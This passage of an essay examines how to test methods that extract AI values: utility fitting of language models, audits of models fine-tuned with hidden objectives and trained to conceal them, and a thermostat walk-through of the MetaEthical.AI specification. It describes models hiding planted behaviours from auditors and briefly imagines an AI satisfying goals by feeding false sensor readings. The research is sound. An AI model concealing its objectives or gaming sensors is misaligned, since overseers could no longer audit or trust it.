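Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied value extraction to 23 language models without planting anything. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was close to

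Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, for example, the model should prefer x 92% of the time.

More capable models were more coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The more capable models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have developed value systems of their own.

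These tests show that a utility function summarises a model's answers well, but coherence is not evidence that the function is the right one. For example, a program that always preferred the event whose description came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle of preferences, so the method would fit its choices well with a utility function that ranked events in alphabetical order. The gamble and painting tests make such a trivial explanation unlikely for language models, but they can't show whether the answers express the model's own values, imitate people in its training data or reflect how the question was asked.

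This uncertainty matters most for the paper's most alarming results. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, but nobody had specified whether this was a value or a bias.

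In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues knew the target because they simulated a citizens' assembly, recorded its preferences and fine-tuned a model to share them. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 41.7% to 79.6%. This measures how well the training worked, but not how well the extraction method recovers values. To test recovery, researchers could give the fine-tuned model to someone who had never seen the assembly's preferences and ask them to estimate its utility function.

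### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on narrow data changes a small, interpretable part of a network. An objective that arose gradually during ordinary training might be more widely spread and harder to detect. In their results, the investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the models had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% when they had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

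Sheshadri and colleagues test every tool on models trained in different ways, which exposes tools that work by finding traces of one kind of training. Giving the model generated texts to continue led to success in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group. All 56 models still come from deliberate fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which method best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models.

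Planting can also make an objective harder to find, because these models had extra training to hide it. An objective that arose by accident might be easy to discover by asking the model. If planted objectives are easier to find overall, a tool's failures are more informative than its successes, because a tool that can't find a narrow, deliberately planted behaviour is unlikely to do better with a diffuse one. Joselowitz and Bou's models are somewhat closer to the natural case, since they learned from a reward for their own answers instead of from examples of the finished behaviour. But their main objective, avoiding toxic language, was simple and known in advance.

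### Whether the tester knows what was planted

The corridor agent's reward is whatever the tester wrote in its table. With a language model, the tester writes the training data and has to infer what the model learned. In Joselowitz and colleagues' larger model, training lowered the probability of toxic output only from 23.7% to 22.2%. A procedure that reported a strong aversion to toxicity in this model would match the reward used in training but might describe the model poorly.

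Sheshadri and colleagues check that the planted behaviour appears, and treat the models' confessions before concealment training as further evidence. These checks establish the behaviour more firmly than the objective behind it. A model trained to flatter may aim to please the user, to prolong the conversation or only to produce compliments, so the tester can still be unsure of the objective that planting was meant to make known. The original model may also have had quirks of its own, and an investigator who correctly finds one of those gets no credit.

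It can also be unclear whether a planted objective belongs to the model or to a character it plays. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to play a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, and reminded them of the role during the audits. Plunkett and colleagues' models learned 100 sets of preferences, one for each character, including Macbeth. A procedure that recovers Macbeth's preferences about condos shows how the model chooses on his behalf, but not what the model values when it isn't playing a character.

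The best way to address these doubts is to do what Plunkett and colleagues did and measure what the model learned, without assuming that it matches what the tester intended. Their measurement is a small value-extraction procedure, so it could make the same mistakes as the procedure under test. The random weights limit this risk, because a shared assumption about sensible preferences can't produce a correlation of 0.84 with random numbers. A tester can then score a new procedure against both the planted weights and the model's later choices. If the procedure's weights differ from the planted ones but predict new choices better under the same choice rule, the error is more likely to be in the planting than in the procedure.

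## A small run of the full specification and what its result would show

The early stages of MetaEthical.AI are simple enough to work through by hand if the agent is a thermostat. The run below is an illustration that no one has carried out as an experiment.

### A thermostat with two readings

The agent controls the heating in a room where 20 degrees is comfortable. Its brain is a single cell that comes on when the room is below 20 degrees, and the heating runs only while the cell is on. The tester built the agent to keep the room comfortable, so the ground truth is that it wants comfort.

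At least two decision algorithms fit this brain. In the comfort reading, the agent wants the room as close to 20 degrees as possible and believes that heating warms it. In the discomfort reading, it wants the room as far from 20 degrees as possible and believes that heating cools it. Suppose the agent expects the temperature to move by one degree whether it heats or not:

| Room | Comfort reading | Discomfort reading |
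|---|---|---|
| 19° | Expects 20° with heating and 18° without, so it heats | Expects 18° with heating and 20° without, so it heats |
| 21° | Expects 22° with heating and 20° without, so it stops | Expects 20° with heating and 22° without, so it stops |

The two readings give the same policy. Reversing only the want, or only the belief, would have given the opposite policy.

None of Ku's conditions for choosing a decision algorithm distinguishes between the two. Both translate the cell as a belief that the room is cold, and both then reach the same decision as the brain. They are about equally long, because each has one want and one belief. They explain the same brain states, so they are equally ambitious. Neither contains contradictory probabilities. Instrumental rationality excluded the reversed corridor agent because it always picked what it liked least, but it doesn't exclude the agent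 that wants discomfort, which always picks what it likes most given its false belief.

A preference for true beliefs would break the tie, since heating does warm the room. Philosophers often include such a preference in the principle of charity, but *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires beliefs to be coherent, not true. Adding a preference for truth could also cause errors. If an agent walks to a closed noodle shop because it falsely believes the shop is open, a program that strongly favored true beliefs might wrongly infer that the agent just likes the walk.

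### What is the switch connected to?

A commenter on LessWrong raised a closely related problem with Ku's approach. If a metal spring opens and closes a thermostat's switch, the commenter wrote, nobody can say what the thermostat's goals are without knowing whether the switch runs a heater or an air conditioner. The same thermostat brain keeps the room near 20 degrees when connected to a heater, but when connected to an air conditioner it cools a cold room further and lets a hot room get hotter, as an agent that wanted discomfort would.

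The commenter concluded that desires depend on an agent's surroundings as well as its brain. Someone who first met a human with electrodes stimulating the brain's pleasure centres might think humans value pleasant brain states, while someone who first met humans in their ancestral environment might think they value nutritious food and healthy babies.

Ku replied that the simplest systems with beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states. On this account, the thermostat's goal is about its cold signal, no matter what the switch controls.

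This answers the question about wiring, but the two readings remain tied because both still fit every decision. Under the comfort reading, the agent now wants its signal to change, and believes that heating turns the signal off and stopping the heating turns it on. Under the discomfort reading, the agent wants its signal to stay as it is, and believes that heating keeps the signal on and stopping the heating keeps it off.

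### An agent that learns what its switch does

Suppose the tester now builds a thermostat that can learn. It has four cells:

- The *cold cell* is on when the room is below 20 degrees.
- The *trend cell* is on when the room has got warmer over the last minute.
- The *switch cell* is on if the switch was on during that minute.
- The *link cell* stores what the agent has learned about its switch.

Each minute, the agent turns the switch on if the cold cell and the link cell match (both on or both off), and otherwise turns the switch off. It then turns the link cell on if the trend cell and the switch cell match, and off if they don't.

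In the comfort reading, a link cell that is on means "the switch warms the room". In the discomfort reading, it means "the switch cools the room". Both readings still predict every decision, but they no longer make equal sense of the learning:

| Switch was | Room got | Comfort reading: agent concludes that the switch | Discomfort reading: agent concludes that the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Warmer | Warms the room | Cools the room |
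| On | Cooler | Cools the room | Warms the room |
| Off | Cooler | Warms the room | Cools the room |
| Off | Warmer | Cools the room | Warms the room |

In the discomfort reading, the agent draws the wrong conclusion from everything it sees. Suppose the temperature rises 90% of the time when a switch that warms the room is on, and 10% of the time when a switch that cools it is on. If the agent starts out thinking the two kinds of switch equally likely and then sees a rise with the switch on, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that the switch warms the room. The agent instead concludes that the switch cools it.

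Ku's condition of probabilistic coherence can therefore break the tie only if the program applies it to changes in belief, because "the room is cold and the switch cools it" is coherent at any single moment. A tester should check that the program compares each state with the next.

The discomfort reading still works if the program translates the trend cell, when it is on, as "the room got cooler." Every conclusion in the last column then makes sense, but the agent would seem to believe that a room can go from cold to hot while getting cooler. If separate sensors control the cold cell and the trend cell, the connection between them is in the room, not the brain, so a program that looks only at the brain could miss this contradiction.

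If each signal refers to its own occurrence, as in Ku's account of reference, the program can't swap the meaning of the trend cell. In sensory terms, the agent wants the trend signal on whenever the cold signal is on, and off whenever the cold signal is off. In the world model, low temperatures cause the cold signal and rising temperatures cause the trend signal. Together, these facts describe an agent that wants comfort. The agent's own concepts might still not extend beyond its signals, in which case "comfort" describes what would satisfy it, not anything it thinks about.

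Dennett describes the general pattern in *True Believers*. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states mean very little. As a device gets more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations fit it, and it starts to respond when someone changes its surroundings. The learning thermostat is a small example. If someone connects its switch to an air conditioner, it makes a cold room colder for two minutes, resets its link cell, and uses the air conditioner correctly from then on.

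### Conditions that a small agent can't test

Compression is supposed to favour decision algorithms that explain a brain briefly. It has little effect on the choice of explanation for a thermostat, because mentioning a goal doesn't make the description shorter. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a thermostat that "does what it can" to keep a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but a single mechanical rule covers the same behaviour: its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70.

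The commenter who asked about the wiring also made this point more broadly. A being that could predict every particle in a person's brain would not need to mention beliefs or wants. Ku attributes content because it gives a "better explanation", and the commenter asked for whom it is better. Dennett had imagined similar beings, Martians who predict the stock market from physics alone, and he argues that they would still miss something objective. When a broker orders 500 shares, countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these movements have in common.

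A tester who wants compression to matter therefore needs an agent in which many brain states amount to the same belief. The tester could store the belief about the switch in five cells instead of one and let the majority decide. Half of the 32 possible patterns would then represent the belief that the switch warms the room, and an account that mentions the belief would be much shorter than one that lists the patterns.

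Kolmogorov complexity is also a problem at this size because it depends on the programming language. The difference between any two languages is at most a constant, and a constant of 100 bits is negligible for a brain. But a complete table of how the thermostat decides and learns takes only 32 bits, one for the decision and one for the new link cell in each of 16 states. The choice of language could therefore easily determine which reading is shorter.

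The thermostat tests the later stages even less. It has no criteria for what to value, so simulated reflection can only return the wants it started with, and a program with a badly broken reflection stage could pass. Testing that stage would require adding a rule to the thermostat, such as "discard any target temperature that came from advertising", and cells to store the target and its origin.

Testing the merging stage requires a second agent. The commenter pointed out that whether two thermostats' goals are consistent depends on how the thermostats are connected to the world. If each goal concerns only the thermostat's own signals, the goals can hardly conflict, even if one thermostat keeps a room at 18 degrees and the other keeps the same room at 22. An AI system could satisfy both by feeding false readings to their sensors. A tester who expected a compromise temperature would count this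 as a failure of the merging stage, though the cause would be the earlier decision about what the goals refer to.

### The size of the search

Working by hand was possible because the example considered only a few readings. Ku's program has to search all the possible implementation functions, each of which translates brain states into decision states. The four cells have 2⁴, or 16, possible states. Suppose the decision algorithm has four: the agent believes that the room is cold or hot, and that the switch warms or cools it. Each brain state can translate into any of the four, so there are

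4¹⁶ = 4,294,967,296

functions, or about 4.3 billion. A fifth binary cell doubles the number of brain states and raises the total to 4³², about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a billion functions per second would need about four seconds for the first search and 585 years for the second. With ten cells there would be about 10⁶¹⁶ functions, and that is before the program considers any larger decision algorithm.

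Most of these functions fail Ku's requirement that both routes lead to the same decision. If the agent wants comfort, two of the four decision states lead it to turn the switch on and two lead it to turn the switch off. Each brain state must translate into one of the two states that lead to the right decision, which leaves 2¹⁶, or 65,536, functions. Another 65,536 pass if the agent wants discomfort. Nearly all of them are absurd, because the beliefs they assign about the room change whenever some unrelated cell does.

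The work Ku drew on for this requirement suggests how to narrow the search. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary physical system, including a rock, carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Putnam labels whatever states the rock passes through with the steps of the computation. Chalmers replies that the labels must also be right for steps the rock never takes, so that if it were in a given state, it would have to move to the correct next one.

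The tester has to account for this when writing the causal model. Suppose the link cell starts on, and the room warms whenever the switch is on and cools whenever it is off. The trend cell and the switch cell then always match, so the link cell never turns off, and 12 of the 16 brain states never occur. A model based on a log of this run would not show that the agent can learn, and the discomfort reading would tie again.

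Even this requirement is too weak if it treats each brain state as a single unit. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that output zero whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second works out whether the number is prime before outputting zero. If the first machine also had a record of its inputs and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, a suitable labelling of its states would make it count as the second. Someone testing MetaEthical.AI could add such a record and dial to the thermostat without affecting its decisions, then check that the program still returns the same values.

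Chalmers therefore requires the parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Suppose each of the thermostat's two beliefs must correspond to its own cell. The first belief can go with any of four cells and the second with any of the remaining three, and each cell can be translated in two ways, so the number of functions falls from 4.3 billion to 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48. Of these, four fit every decision if the agent wants comfort, and four if it wants discomfort. A fifth cell would raise the total only to 80.

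This reduction might not carry over to people, since a brain may spread one belief over millions of cells that also store others. If the program allowed groups of cells to overlap, the count would rise sharply again. The philosopher Curtis Brown objects that finite systems without inputs still have trivial implementations under Chalmers's stricter account. The tester should therefore model the thermostat as receiving signals from the room, rather than merge the two into one closed system.

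One commenter thought that a version of MetaEthical.AI with limited computing power and heuristic models could surely be built. It would have to find good candidates without listing them all, and it could return the wrong values simply because its search missed the right ones.

### Four places to look after a failure

Suppose someone builds this limited version, runs it on the thermostat that learns, and gets the answer "wants discomfort". Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. Scientists also need what philosophers call *auxiliary assumptions* to derive a prediction, for example that their instruments work. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false.

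Here the prediction that the program will return "wants comfort" depends on four things: the specification is right, the approximations are good enough, the code does what the specification requires, and the tester's answer is correct. The tester can check them separately:

| Possible fault | Check | Sign of this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Score a few readings by hand and compare the scores with the program's | The scores differ |
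| Approximation | Replace the compression method, or search every candidate | The answer changes |
| Tester's answer | Ask other people to work out the answer from the agent's design | They disagree with the tester or with each other |
| Specification | Apply the exact definitions by hand | The definitions themselves give the wrong answer |

It makes sense to check the code first, since Ku expected the untested parts to contain more bugs. The tester can narrow down the fault by replacing one stage's output with the correct output. For example, if the program is given the right decision algorithm for the thermostat and then returns the right values, the fault is in the search for the algorithm. If it still returns the wrong values, a later stage is faulty, though the search may be too.

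Very small agents are useful for checking approximations because the exact search is still feasible. With 4.3 billion functions, a tester can run both the heuristic search and the complete one and check whether they return the same candidate. Kolmogorov complexity is harder to check because it can't be computed in general. The tester can instead pick a very limited language in which every program stops, find the shortest description by exhaustive search, and repeat this with other languages. If the answer varies between reasonable languages, the result depends on the approximation, which isn't necessarily a fault in the definition. Ku expects a scaled-down version to use heuristics, but wants the AI to have an accurate concept of what they approximate.

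The tester's own answer may be wrong, as it could be for the corridor agent whose brain represents only smells. A thermostat with a candle under its sensor would stop heating a freezing room, so "wants its signals to behave in a certain way" may be a better answer than "wants a comfortable room". The tester should write down which answers count as correct before running the program, or they will be tempted to accept whatever it returns.

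Dennett argues that when a person holds contradictory beliefs or deceives themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe and want. If he is right, a test shouldn't count it as a failure when a program returns two answers for such an agent.

If the specification's exact definitions give the wrong answer, the specification is at fault. A tester can find this out without running anything, as the tie in the simplest thermostat shows. No code was involved in that tie, so either Ku's conditions need an addition or the tester was wrong to expect a single answer from an agent with one cell.

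After a failure, researchers can always save the specification by changing something else. Astronomers did this in the nineteenth century when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They kept Newton's theory, assumed there was another planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity. Only the assumption about Neptune led to a new prediction that came true.

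Ku's program is easy to repair in this way. In the discussion section of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she describes it as a scaffold in which someone who disagrees with one component could substitute another theory. She hopes that any component replaced will turn out to be like Newtonian mechanics, which remains a good approximation, rather than phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. If a tester adds a preference for true beliefs and the thermostat then passes, the result is no evidence for the new version, because the tester chose the addition to make the thermostat pass. Evidence would have to come from agents that the tester hadn't yet tried, including some with false beliefs.

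### How much a pass should raise confidence

A pass is evidence for a specification only to the extent that a wrong specification would probably have failed. Suppose a tester gives MetaEthical.AI a 20% chance of being right before the test. If it is right, the run has a 90% chance of passing, with the other 10% allowing for bugs and poor approximations. If it is wrong, the run still has a 60% chance of passing. These numbers are only for illustration. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is right after a pass is

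(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 0.27,

and after a failure it is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.02 / 0.34 = 0.06.

The pass raises confidence only a little because a wrong specification would usually have passed too. A 60% pass rate for wrong specifications is realistic for the thermostat, since a program that chose between "comfort" and "discomfort" by tossing a coin would pass half the time. The failure changes confidence more because a wrong specification is four times as likely to fail as a correct one.

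Changing the test changes both results:

| Test | Pass rate if right | Pass rate if wrong | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| More demanding answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Code with many bugs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Settings adjusted until the run passes | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | No failures |

A tester can make the test harder by asking for the target temperature as well as the direction of the want. With 20 possible temperatures, a program that guessed would pass one time in 40. The row for code with many bugs gives a good reason to finish the unit tests first. With that many bugs, even a correct specification would fail half the time, so a failure would be little evidence about the specification.

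The last row describes a temptation that is hard to avoid with Ku's program, because someone has to decide how to weight compression, coherence, rationality and ambition against each other. If the tester adjusts these weights until the thermostat passes, the pass was guaranteed, so confidence stays at 20%. The tester could still learn something by fixing the weights and then testing new agents.

### Ten passes from one family of agents

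If the tests were independent, weak evidence would add up quickly. Each pass in the original example multiplies the odds that the specification is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 4, so after ten passes they would be about 14 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Tests on similar agents aren't independent. Suppose the tester writes ten decision algorithms with different target temperatures, turns each into a causal model, and has the program recover each algorithm from its model. All ten agents have distinct beliefs and preferences that combine rationally into decisions, which is the structure Ku's theory says people have. If human brains lack this structure, the specification could be wrong about people and still pass all ten tests for the same reason it passed the first.

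Suppose that once a specification has passed on one of these agents, it passes on each of the others with probability 99% if it is right and 95% if it is wrong. Ten passes then raise confidence that it is right from 20% to only 35%. A pass on an eleventh agent of the same kind would add less than one percentage point.

Testing agents built from a different theory, as in a crossed design, would be more useful. One could be a network that learned its habits through reward and has no separate cells for beliefs. Another could have two control systems that have different target temperatures and take turns controlling the switch. The tester could also have the agents built by someone who has never read Ku's specification, which would make it harder to build in her assumptions unnoticed. However, the less an agent resembles a decision algorithm, the harder it is to state what it values.

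For a system with no goals, the tester could use Dennett's example of a lectern, which someone could describe as perfectly rational and determined to stay at the centre of the civilised world. This description "predicts" that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew it would and chose the desire to fit. If the program returns a utility function for the lectern with as much confidence as for the thermostat, its answer for the thermostat deserves less trust.

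### From a thermostat to a brain

Engineers who use simulation models distinguish between *verification*, checking that the code correctly computes the model, and *validation*, checking that the model matches the real system well enough for its intended use. A flight simulator may be valid for training pilots in ordinary flight but useless for studying a stall. MetaEthical.AI is intended for adult human brains, so running it successfully on a thermostat, even many times, would mostly be verification.

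Engineers can learn about an aircraft from a scale model in a wind tunnel because they know which quantities, such as the ratio of inertia to friction in the air, have to match for air to flow the same way around both. Nobody knows what would have to match between a thermostat and a brain. Dennett thinks that the same principles of interpretation apply to both and that they differ only in degree, but he also thinks the difference is so great that understanding how a simple system works inside is very little help in understanding a person.

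Some problems that arise with small systems could disappear with larger ones. Dennett cites the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared interpreting minds to breaking codes. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions that both make sense. If this also holds for brains, a program that can't choose between several interpretations of a thermostat may be able to settle on one for a person, because a person's beliefs and wants constrain each other in far more ways.

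However, the comparison covers only unrelated solutions. An agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises its negative are related by a simple rule, so added complexity alone doesn't distinguish them. Extra complexity separated the comfort and discomfort readings only because the agent learned from what it sensed. Adding twenty more cells that played no part in learning would not have separated them.

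A tester could investigate this by building agents of increasing size and recording, at each size, how many readings score nearly as well as the best one and how often the best one is right. It would help to predict these results before each run. If fewer readings come close to the best one as the agents grow, the ties were probably a problem only for small agents. But if the best reading is also wrong more often, larger agents will make the failure harder to notice.
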